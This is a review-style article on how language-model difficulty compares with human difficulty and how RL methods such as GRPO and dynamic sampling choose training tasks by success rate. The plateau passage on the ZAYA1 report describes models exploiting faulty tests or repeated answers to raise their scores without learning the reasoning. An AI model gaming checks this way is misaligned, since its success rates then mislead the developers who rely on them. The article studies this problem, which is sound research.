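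The majority votes of the model runs and of the people differed on 26.4% of clips. Two unrelated test-takers with the same accuracies would differ on about 39%, so the model and people did tend somewhat to find the same clips hard. Random halves of the human group differed from each other on only 4.8% of clips, but each half had about 50 people, and averaging over that many removes most individual error. Still, the differences between the model and people were far from random. V-JEPA2 did 11.8 percentage points better than people on clips about linked objects and 10.5 points worse on dominoes, gaps that an overall accuracy score hides.

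On the clips that most people got wrong, people averaged 31% and V-JEPA2 averaged 50%. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the model's higher score doesn't show that it is better at judging these clips. People score below chance because the clips mislead them, and the clips don't mislead the model in the same way.

### Reading difficulty from inside a model

We can look for signs of difficulty in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, as well as in its results. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, do this with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations. They choose the weights so that the sum predicts a known label, here the difficulty of a problem, and then check the prediction on problems they held back.

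Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty, using 500 problems from each dataset. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), where the difficulty labels came from students' results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the labels. On GSM8K, where the labels came from other language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. Probes trained on larger models did somewhat better on the AMC problems, but model size made little difference on GSM8K.

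Lugoloobi and Russell then trained one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and fitted new probes after each step. The model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for the student-based labels stayed stable or improved, but probes for the model-based labels got worse across many layers, by up to half. They conclude that human labels capture a stable signal that training strengthens, while labels from model performance become misaligned as models improve.

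This would be an important result for anyone who selects training tasks by success rate, but the comparison has a serious confound. The student-based labels belong to AMC problems and the model-based labels to GSM8K problems. The two datasets differ in subject matter and range of difficulty, and either difference could produce the gap between 0.88 and 0.58. The drop during training might also reflect something about school word problems rather than the source of the labels. Or it may simply occur because the GSM8K labels describe a fixed set of older models, which the model being trained resembles less as it improves. The result also comes from one training run of one small model.

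The later study by Lugoloobi and colleagues removes the main confound from the first finding by using the same AMC problems to measure student difficulty and the model's own success rate. The gap remained across five model settings, with probes reaching 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. The study doesn't follow a model through training, so the evidence for the reported decay still comes from the earlier experiment.

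It also changes the definition of model difficulty, because the earlier labels were pooled over many models. The success rates for the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, are also rough because it had only five attempts per problem. But the smaller models had 50, and their probes still reached only 0.64, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Activations may predict student difficulty better than model success only because student difficulty is easier to predict from a problem's text. Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted both from weighted word counts alone, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 for student difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for model success. Much of what makes an AMC problem hard for students is apparently visible in its vocabulary. Activations added 0.09 to 0.15 to the correlation for student difficulty and 0.15 to 0.19 for model success. By that comparison, they were at least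 as informative about the model's own success as about students' difficulty.

The same study found that as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the correlation between student difficulty and the probe's prediction of model difficulty fell, from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the highest. The model still wrote longer solutions to the problems that students found hard, including many that it solved reliably, so a long solution is weak evidence that a problem is hard for the model. In the code study, however, models were more often wrong on the items with the longest reasoning. What length indicates therefore seems to depend on whether the model is near the limit of its ability.

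### Can models tell what they will get wrong?

If models could judge which problems are hard for them, developers could ask for a difficulty rating, which would take much less compute than running many attempts. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested this with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and 38 models. Each model rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 in a fresh conversation, without solving it. The study measured the model's accuracy on each problem over ten separate attempts, five with a request for an explanation and five without.

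The ratings were a poor guide. Their correlation with the model's own accuracy was −0.185, where a good judge of difficulty would be close to −1. There was plenty of variation to predict, since accuracy on individual problems ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%. Grouping the problems by rating shows where the ratings failed:

| Model's own rating | Accuracy | Accuracy with an irrelevant passage added |
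|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter (1.0 to 4.0) | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| Second quarter (4.2 to 6.5) | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| Third quarter (6.6 to 7.5) | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| Hardest quarter (7.6 to 9.5) | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could pick out a group of especially hard problems, but their ratings did not separate the easiest quarter from the second-easiest at all. Even on the problems they rated easiest, they were wrong a third of the time.

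The last column comes from a second version of each problem, in which Akimitsu added a passage that looked relevant but left the correct answer unchanged. Overall accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, but the models rated these versions 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale. That difference could be chance (p = 0.071), but there is no sign that the ratings reflect the added difficulty. Accuracy fell most on the problems rated easiest, partly because in 42% of the cases in the hardest quarter the model had never solved the original problem, so its accuracy couldn't fall.

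Akimitsu had no results from students, so the experiment can't show whether the ratings matched human difficulty instead. They might have, because "How difficult is this problem?" doesn't specify for whom, and a model that learned from human writing could easily answer for a typical student. The exam study has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues report that models are almost blind to their own limits, because a model rated an item it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56% of the time on average (67% for GPT-5), where chance is 50%. But those ratings were predictions about students. They show that a model's estimate of student difficulty hardly predicts its own errors. They don't show that the model would be unable to predict those errors if asked directly.

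Activations may predict a model's success better than ratings do. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on activations to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, the equivalent figure was between 64% and 85%, depending on the model and its settings. The lowest value came from GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, which was also its most accurate. The probes must be trained on problems with known results, so developers need fewer attempts but still need some.

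### What agreement depends on

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing 0.42 from one with 0.13 from another means little. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because they hold most things fixed. In the exam study, the same 21 models agreed with students much more on SAT mathematics (0.39) than on medical questions (0.13). Medical licensing questions depend heavily on knowledge that students must memorise but models have mostly absorbed from text. In mathematics, some things that make a problem hard for students, such as a long chain of steps, may also cause errors in models.

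Agreement with people also depends on the model. On the same 100 pieces of code, different models' correlations with the same students ranged from 0.02 to 0.47. More capable models don't reliably agree more with people. Models that played Spelling Bee better were also more human-like, but in the code study the most accurate model had a lower correlation with the students than Phi-4 Mini, which was nearly always wrong. When a model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong, its results vary little across tasks, so there is little to compare with people's results.

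The answer also depends on how human difficulty is measured. On the same MATH problems and models, Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 for answer length and −0.08 for the number of steps. They also found that the human measures don't consistently agree with one another, so no model could match them all. Success rates from large groups of people largely avoid this problem, and the studies that use them mostly find correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. Even at the upper end of that range, a model and people disagree about which item is harder in more than a third of pairs. A developer who labels tasks by a model's success rate therefore can't assume that people will find the "easy" ones easy.

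## How do training methods choose tasks by the learner's own success?

Training has to suit the learner, so a difficulty rating that differs from human judgment may still be the right one for choosing the next task. Researchers first ordered training examples by hand and later used the learner's own errors to order them. Developers of language models now also drop tasks based on how many of the model's latest attempts were correct.

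### From a teacher's order to the learner's own

A *curriculum* is a planned order of training examples, usually from easy to hard. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, hypothesized that a curriculum speeds up training and can lead to a better final model, because the learner is less likely to get stuck in a poor solution that small adjustments can't improve. Someone has to supply the order, which was obvious in their experiments. For example, telling equilateral triangles from squares is easier than telling triangles of any shape from quadrilaterals of any shape.

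Few real datasets are so clear. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, also warned that what people find intuitively easy may not be easy for the algorithm. In their method, *self-paced learning*, the learner's current loss decides. Every training example $i$ has a switch $v_i$, which is 1 if the learner trains on the example and 0 if it doesn't. In each round, the algorithm looks for the model parameters $w$ and the switches that minimise

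$$r(w) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, f_i(w) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Here $f_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$, $r(w)$ is a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, and $K$ is a number the developer sets. The last term lowers the total for every example the learner includes. Without it, the best choice would be to exclude every example.

The terms that involve one example add up to $v_i\,(f_i(w) - 1/K)$. Including an example lowers the total only if its loss, $f_i(w)$, is below $1/K$, so the algorithm keeps only those examples.

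After each round, Kumar and colleagues divided $K$ by 1.3, which raises the threshold by 30%. Here are two rounds with five invented examples:

| Example | Loss at the start | Round 1, threshold 1.0 | Loss after round 1 | Round 2, threshold 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Keep | 0.1 | Keep |
| B | 0.6 | Keep | 0.4 | Keep |
| C | 0.9 | Keep | 0.7 | Keep |
| D | 1.2 | Leave out | 1.1 | Keep |
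| E | 2.5 | Leave out | 2.7 | Leave out |

Example D joins the training set partly because the threshold has risen and partly because training on A, B and C has made D slightly easier. E has become harder because the model has been fitting the other examples. If E's loss stays at 2.7, it joins in round 5, when the threshold reaches 2.86. Self-paced learning postpones hard examples but eventually trains on all of them.

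The gains from self-paced learning were uneven. In one experiment, the model had to recognise DNA sequences that bind to each of five proteins. The usual training method got stuck on one protein, and self-paced learning cut the test error there from 35.4% to 30.8%. On the other four, the error changed by 0.6 percentage points or less, and the average run took 1,287 seconds instead of 824. According to *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, a fixed curriculum ignores feedback from the learner, while self-paced learning can't use a teacher's knowledge and is prone to fitting the quirks of its training examples.

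Both methods assume that the learner sees the correct answer to each example, so even a very hard example pushes the parameters in a useful direction. In RLVR, the model receives only scores for its own attempts, so the best tasks to train on are of medium difficulty, rather than easy as in the other two methods.

### What a group of attempts teaches

Many developers train with variants of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model first makes a group of $G$ attempts at one item, often 16. A checker then gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Next, the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

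$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's *advantage*. Training then raises the probability of the words in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how far one update can go. Older methods needed a second trained model to estimate how well an attempt should have gone, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

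A correct attempt has a larger advantage when fewer attempts are correct. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, and the other fifteen have −0.26 each.

If all 16 attempts are correct, the average is 1, and every $r_i$ minus the average is 0. If all 16 are wrong, the average is 0, and the differences are again 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so in practice the software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) With every advantage at 0, the item has no effect on the model, whether the model has mastered it or can't do it at all.

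An item with a true success rate of $p$ gives 16 correct attempts with probability $p^{16}$ and 16 wrong ones with probability $(1-p)^{16}$. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches anything, is therefore

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

| True success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Groups needed, on average, to get one mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
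| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |

The formula is symmetrical, so an item the model solves 99% of the time also gives a mixed group only 15% of the time.

### Why developers aim for half right

Variance is a common measure of how much a mixed group can teach. Since the reward is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and both have the average $p$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

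$$p - p^2 = p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The last form shows that the variance is largest when $p$ is one half, where it is 0.25. At a success rate of 10% it is 0.09, and at 1% it is about 0.01. Two random attempts at an item get different marks with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance, and GRPO learns from such differences.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call $p(1-p)$ an item's *learnability*. They argue that, under several training algorithms, the improvement from one small update is at most $p(1-p)$ times a factor that depends on how strongly the model's word probabilities respond to its parameters. The proof assumes that some quantities are uncorrelated. This upper bound implies that one step of training on items with success rates near 0% or 100% can't improve the model much, but not that a step on items near 50% will improve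 it a lot.

Standard GRPO is an exception, as Foster and colleagues note, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect. In a mixed group with a share $p$ of correct attempts, the average squared advantage is

$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = 1$$

for any $p$. Under standard GRPO, the success rate therefore matters mostly through the chance of getting a mixed group at all, and that chance is already 81% at a success rate of 10%. The argument for aiming at one half is better suited to versions without the division. Foster and colleagues report that several teams got much better results that way when they tried to reproduce DeepSeek's training.

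Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer another derivation. They measure how far the starting model is from the ideal one, where "ideal" means the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the weight on staying close. For a single item this distance is

$$\ln\!\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

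Bae and colleagues state that the distance is always at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. That is only approximately true, and only for large $\beta$. With $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the exact distance is 0.120, which is below the stated minimum of 0.125. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact distance is largest at a success rate of about 10%. Some developers also drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then the derivation doesn't apply. There are good theoretical reasons to avoid items with success rates of 0% or 100%, but only weak ones to prefer 50% to 20%, so experiments have to settle that choice.

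### Three ways to filter

The mildest filter removes only items that the model gets right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced it as *dynamic sampling*. At each training step, the system makes 16 attempts at each item in a batch, applies the filter, and draws more items until 512 remain. The researchers had noticed that the share of items with 16 correct answers kept growing during training. Fewer and fewer items in each batch therefore had any effect, which made the updates noisier.

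Bae and colleagues also filter during training but can set stricter limits. For instance, their filter can keep only items with a success rate between 30% and 70% in the current group (5 to 11 correct attempts out of 16). With 16 attempts, a hard item with a true success rate of 10% passes dynamic sampling 81% of the time but passes this stricter filter only 1.7% of the time.

Foster and colleagues rank items by learnability instead of setting limits. At each step, their method draws four times as many items as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the top quarter. The selection therefore changes as the model improves.

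None of these methods checks whether an item is worth learning. Foster and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a coin just came up heads or tails. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so the question has the highest possible learnability, even though there is nothing to learn from it.

### How much the filters help

The measured gains are consistent. In each row below, the only intended difference is the selection of items, and the scores are percentages on test problems:

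| Study and algorithm | Model | Test | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 42 | 50 |
| Bae and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B | Average of five mathematics tests | 26.3 | 30.1 |
| Bae and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Same five tests | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Foster and colleagues, PPO | Rho-Math-1B | MATH | 19.1 | 21.8 |
| Foster and colleagues, PPO | Rho-Math-1B | GSM8K | 51.1 | 53.2 |
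| Foster and colleagues, VinePPO | Rho-Math-1B | MATH | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Foster and colleagues, VinePPO | Rho-Math-1B | GSM8K | 53.2 | 55.9 |
| Foster and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average of five mathematics tests | 35.5 | 37.1 |

PPO and VinePPO are related algorithms that estimate the value of each step in an answer instead of comparing whole answers. Selection did better in all eight comparisons, which come from three research teams and cover several algorithms and models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Selection also saves training steps. Foster and colleagues' method matched ordinary training's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

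The DAPO gain is the largest. The team started from plain GRPO, which scored 30 on AIME, and added improvements one at a time. The first four raised the score to 42, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50. DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model in twice as many steps. On AIME's 30 problems, the 8-point gain from dynamic sampling equals two to three more problems solved, averaged over 32 runs of the test. That gain might have been larger or smaller if the improvements had been added in a different order.

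Bae and colleagues report a 12-point gain on AMC problems for the 7-billion-parameter model, but they measure it from the model before any reinforcement learning (34.9 to 47.0). Plain GRPO reached 42.2, so the filter itself added 4.8 points. For the smaller model, the 30.1 in the table is the best of five settings. The average of the five is 29.1, still 2.8 points above plain GRPO.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The average score fell from 26.3 to 24.9 when Bae and colleagues removed only the all-wrong groups, and to 24.2 when they removed only the all-correct groups, but it rose to 27.3 when they removed both. Replacing groups that have no effect on the model shouldn't cause such drops, though these groups may have had some effect because Bae and colleagues also gave small rewards for format and language. Gaps of one or two points in this experiment are therefore weak evidence.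 The steady rise from 27.3 to 28.4, 29.8 and 30.1 as the limits tightened is more convincing, though the score levelled off at 29.9 at the tightest setting.

Up-to-date success rates seem to be important. When Bae and colleagues chose items only once, before training, from the starting model's own results, they got 26.3, no better than plain GRPO. Choosing them from the results of a different, larger model gave 28.4. The comparisons in the table show that choosing by the model's own success rate is better than training on everything, but none of them tests an order based on human difficulty, so they can't show that it is better than using a human rating.

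The filters also moved from easier to harder items during training, much as a school curriculum does, without using human ratings of difficulty. Bae and colleagues tested the model from before training and the model from after training on the batches their filter had selected over time. Both did worse on the later batches, so the selected items had become harder for both. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on MATH, the filter selected items with longer reference solutions as training went on.

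The main drawback is that many attempts are discarded. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, found that dynamic sampling generated up to 3 to 9 times more attempts for each batch. Part of the excess came from usable items that didn't fit in the batch, which the developers saved for the next step. Training time doesn't always increase in proportion to the number of attempts. The DAPO team found that total training time hardly changed, because a few very long answers determine how long each step takes and training needed fewer steps. Foster and colleagues measured 280 seconds per step instead of 220 with PPO, but training needed 2.5 times fewer steps, so it was still about twice as fast. With Bae and colleagues' tightest filter, however, finding suitable items took so many attempts that training took longer overall.

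Selection also helps less as training goes on. As the model approached 95% accuracy on its GSM8K training problems, Foster and colleagues had to double the pool of candidates to find enough problems of intermediate difficulty. Test accuracy stayed below 60%, and selection didn't narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. When they applied the method to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, the model barely improved, even though many problems still had high learnability.

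Newer methods allocate attempts more selectively. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for biasing training towards a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems, and gives harder problems more attempts so that a correct one is more likely to appear. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems.

The method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) makes two attempts at each item and gives most of the remaining attempts to items whose results look varied. In a check with eight further attempts, only 7.9% of the items it had given few attempts were of middling difficulty. The paper describes this as a low rate of missed items, but the figure is not the share of all middling items that the method missed. Two attempts at an item with a true success rate of 50% give the same result half the time, so the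 method could still overlook many useful items on any one pass, although they get another chance on the next.

### How developers use success rates in finished models

Developers now use a model's success rate to choose its training tasks. Foster and colleagues list two well-known cases from 2025. Kimi k1.5's training sampled tasks in proportion to their failure rate, and Llama 4's training left out tasks with zero advantage.

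*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), from the Korean company NAVER Cloud, describes two filters. Before reinforcement learning, the developers had the starting model attempt every item several times and removed those with a success rate of exactly 0% or 100%. During training, they also removed from each batch any group of attempts at the same item that all had the same result. They added the second filter because the first can't adapt when a problem that was too hard at the start becomes solvable later. However, the second filter doesn't solve this, because it can't restore items that the first removed. The developers report that it still brought substantial benefits after the first filter, but they give no figures.

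*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. ZAYA1-8B is a reasoning model with about 8 billion parameters from the American company Zyphra. Its reinforcement learning had three stages of reasoning tasks and a final stage for chat and following instructions. Throughout the reasoning stages, the developers used groups of 16 attempts and dynamic sampling. They divided each advantage by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation, which puts more weight on hard tasks. A single correct attempt out of 16 has an advantage of 15 under this rule, compared with 3.87 under standard GRPO.

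In the first stage, the model practised on 84,604 mathematics problems and puzzles, all with an earlier success rate of at most 75% and most with a much lower one. The second stage used 400 programs that generate puzzles of adjustable difficulty. For each program, the developers first searched for the level at which the model solved half the puzzles. They modelled its success rate with the two-parameter formula from item response theory, treating the puzzle setting as the difficulty and the half-right level as the model's ability. They chose 50% because results at that level give the most information about the model's ability, a principle that adaptive tests also use.

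The model could solve puzzles from some programs at difficulty levels above 100, but rarely solved puzzles from others even at level 0. During training, the level went up by one when more than 70% of a group's attempts were correct and down by one when none were.

The third stage combined mathematics and programming. Between major stages, the developers filtered their data again in two passes with the latest version of the model. In the first pass, the model answered in its ordinary instruction mode. In the second, it reasoned at length, under conditions close to those of training but with a lower length limit. The passes removed items that had become too easy, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved. The developers also gave a bonus for short correct answers, which was larger on items that the model solved more often.

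The three reasoning stages took only 1,480 training steps. From the start of reinforcement learning to the final model, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 89.1% on AIME 2026 and from 39.2% to 71.6% on the February 2026 edition of HMMT, another mathematics contest. The developers didn't test the stages or the filters separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from selecting items. They treat this selection as a fundamental part of the training algorithm, mainly because of what they saw when progress stopped.

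Washbourne and colleagues could usually trace a plateau to one of three causes. One was that the items had become too easy, so almost every group contained only correct answers and further training steps had little effect until the developers filtered the data again.

In other cases, the marking or the data was faulty. For example, incomplete tests for a program may let a wrong solution pass, and if most puzzles in a set have the same answer, a model can score well by always giving it. Such faults do little harm early on, when the model still has plenty of real skill to gain. Once its success rate is high, exploiting them can account for most of the remaining gains, and the model learns the shortcut instead of the reasoning. Success rates are a poor way to detect this problem, because the shortcut also raises them.

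The remaining cause was items that were effectively impossible with the number and length of attempts available, so almost every group of attempts was all wrong. More or longer attempts might eventually produce a correct answer, but they would use computing time on an item that may never yield one. Dynamic sampling drops such an item from the batch and draws another.

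## What does a model fail to learn when its tasks are chosen this way?

Filters drop *zero-success items*, which the model has failed in every attempt so far. GRPO learns nothing from these items, but dropping them can still do harm, because the model could learn some of them and others look hard only because of faulty marking. Filters also drop items that the model always gets right, on the assumption that it will keep getting them right.

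### What a score of zero can mean

An item may be beyond the model, for instance because it needs a method the model hasn't learned. The model may also solve it so rarely that no correct attempt has turned up yet. The answer key may be wrong, so the correct answer counts as a mistake. Or the key may be right but the checker rejects correct answers, perhaps because it expects a fraction and the model writes a decimal.

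The success rate is zero in all of these cases, and more attempts help less than one might expect. If a model's true success rate on an item is 1%, the chance that it fails all of 64 attempts is

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

| True success rate | No success in 8 attempts | In 32 | In 64 | In 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 19% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 88% |

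If a model fails a problem 64 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 4.6%. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. In a later evaluation, the same model solved about 7% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts, so some of the earlier runs of 128 failures were due to chance.

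### How common these items are, and how many are faulty

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems. It never solved 147 of them, about 7%. A much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 136 of those, so most were probably sound but hard for the small model.

Other counts are much higher. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each of about 14,000 problems from the DAPO collection. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved 46.6% of them, and Qwen3-8B-Base never solved 25.8%. On a larger version of the collection, Qu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems. That model scores 48% on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-8B-Base scores 5%, so ability can't explain why the stronger model failed on twice the share of problems. Part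 of the reason may be that each answer was limited to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Qu and colleagues warn that cutting off long answers can make easy problems look hard.

Faulty marking can account for a large share of zero scores. *SWE-Gym* is a set of programming tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software, and automatic tests decide whether it has succeeded. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that the tests wrongly reject valid solutions in 55% of the 2,001 tasks audited. The figure was 74% for tasks the model had never solved and 20% for those it had sometimes solved. In about half of the faulty cases, the tests required behaviour that the task description never asked for. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the description, the model's score rose by an average of 2.1 correct attempts out of 8, and on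 one task a single added sentence raised it from 0 to 7. Scores on unchanged tasks stayed the same.

Checkers for mathematics make similar errors. *TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a checker were correct, and that most of these differed from the reference answer in language, format or notation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. These errors are systematic. When the reference answer uses unusual notation, the checker can reject the same correct answer every time, even on an item that the model solves easily. A checker that rejected one correct answer in ten at random would almost never reject every correct answer to such an item.

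Selecting items that the model fails therefore concentrates the errors. Suppose that 2% of Zhu and Han's 2,000 problems had wrong answer keys and that the model never gave those wrong answers. Those 40 problems would make up 27% of the 147 zero-success items. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) reports a real example with a model that answers questions about images. Among 100 of the model's apparent failures, 37 had wrong labels. In an unselected sample, the author disagreed with the labels on 16.6% of question pairs.

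Under plain GRPO, faulty items that the model never solves do little direct harm, but they become harmful when a developer makes a special effort to train the model on them. In the image study, training on unchecked failures lowered accuracy on a separately labelled test from 87.4% to 80.8%, while training on failures that had passed a check raised it to about 92%.

### Long waits and sudden jumps

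Zhu and Han followed their 147 unsolved problems while Qwen3-1.7B trained with GRPO on all 2,000. The share that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from about 2% to 24% in the first 300 to 400 steps and then levelled off. After 1,200 steps, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of them. Some of those may have become solvable, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem usually fails eight times in a row. But the lack of any further rise over 800 steps suggests that more ordinary training would have helped little with most of them.

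*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the moment when a model first solves a previously unsolved problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems and checked each problem with 64 attempts. In one set of runs, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went the other way. Much of this movement could be chance. If a problem's true success rate stays at 1%, two successive 64-attempt checks will show it going from unsolved to solved 25% of the time, and from solved to unsolved equally often.

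Zhu and colleagues also found that, on problems the model was about to solve, its wrong attempts tended to show more uncertainty about the next word in the first fifth of the answer. A developer could use this to choose among items with a measured success rate of zero, although it may only reveal which items had a slightly higher true success rate all along. The researchers used it to penalise some failures more than others, so that even a group of entirely wrong attempts changes the model. With this method, the model solved 80% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 70% under GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 30. There was no such gain on AMC problems, and results with a Llama model were mixed.

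*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles adapted from an old browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers invented, so it can't have seen solutions before. On one family of 742 training puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had no success in 128 attempts, and training it with ordinary GRPO didn't help.

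Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. The programs improved for about 100 training steps, but almost none passed every test. The researchers then went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump *grokking*.

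The number of attempts helps explain the long wait. Each step had 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts in total, so a success rate of 0.1% yields fewer than one correct program per step on average. A developer who filtered by success rate before training would have removed the whole family, and one who watched the results for 400 steps might well have given up. Giving up would have been right for a harder family of puzzles, where the same partial credit never led to a complete solution. Both families started with a score of zero, so that score could not show which one the model would be able to learn.

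### Why adding easier items may not help

Training on easier problems as well might help, if the skills carry over to the hard ones. Qu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with easier ones that had an initial success rate of about 30%. Before training, the model's average success rate on the hard problems was 0.6%. The table gives the rate after training, and its last column shows runs in which the model also received part of a solution for each hard problem.

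| Training problems | Without partial solutions | With partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the fall in the middle column to *ray interference*, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already gets rewards, which hinders progress on everything else. With eight attempts, a problem with a 30% success rate produces a mixed group 94% of the time, compared with 8% for a problem with a 1% success rate. Nearly all the updates therefore come from the easy problems. Those updates change the same parameters that the model uses for the hard problems, and they can make a rare but promising approach even rarer. Hard problems also made up only a fifth of the largest mixture and probably got fewer attempts, which may be a simpler explanation for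 some of the fall.

An experiment that trained a model on just two problems at a time, one easy and one hard, gives more direct evidence of interference. When the easy problem's text closely resembled the hard one's, the model learned the hard problem slightly faster than when it practised that problem alone. When the easy problem was unrelated, learning the hard one took much longer. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, so a developer could not have used the success rate to decide which one to add.

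Sun and colleagues saw the same thing with their puzzles. Two intermediate families were about equally difficult, but only one prepared the model for the target family. The one that helped involved matching patterns of colours, as the target did, while the other treated the colours as binary digits.

A developer could easily miss the damage, because easy problems improved the scores people usually report. In training without partial solutions, adding 1,000 easy problems raised the success rate on AIME 2025 from 49.6% to 61.9% but almost wiped out the gains on the hard problems.

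### Hints and teachers

For partial solutions, Qu and colleagues used the openings of solutions written by people. For each hard problem, they looked for the shortest opening from which the model could succeed at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. The model had to continue from the human text but never to imitate it. Imitating the full solutions gave a success rate of only 2.0% on the hard problems.

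Practising with a hint can help a model solve problems without one. Reasoning models often restate and recheck earlier steps, which gives them practice at reasoning they also use when they start from scratch. Qu and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat anything from the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

Zhu and Han made hints by dividing DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions into steps. Qwen3-1.7B solved 2% of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts with no hint, 34% with a quarter of the steps, and 85% with all of them. The hints turned an impossible problem into a series of problems of graded difficulty. In training, they showed the model a random number of steps, up to a limit for each problem. Whenever the model got at least half of its attempts right with fewer steps than the limit, they lowered the limit to that number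 and never raised it again.

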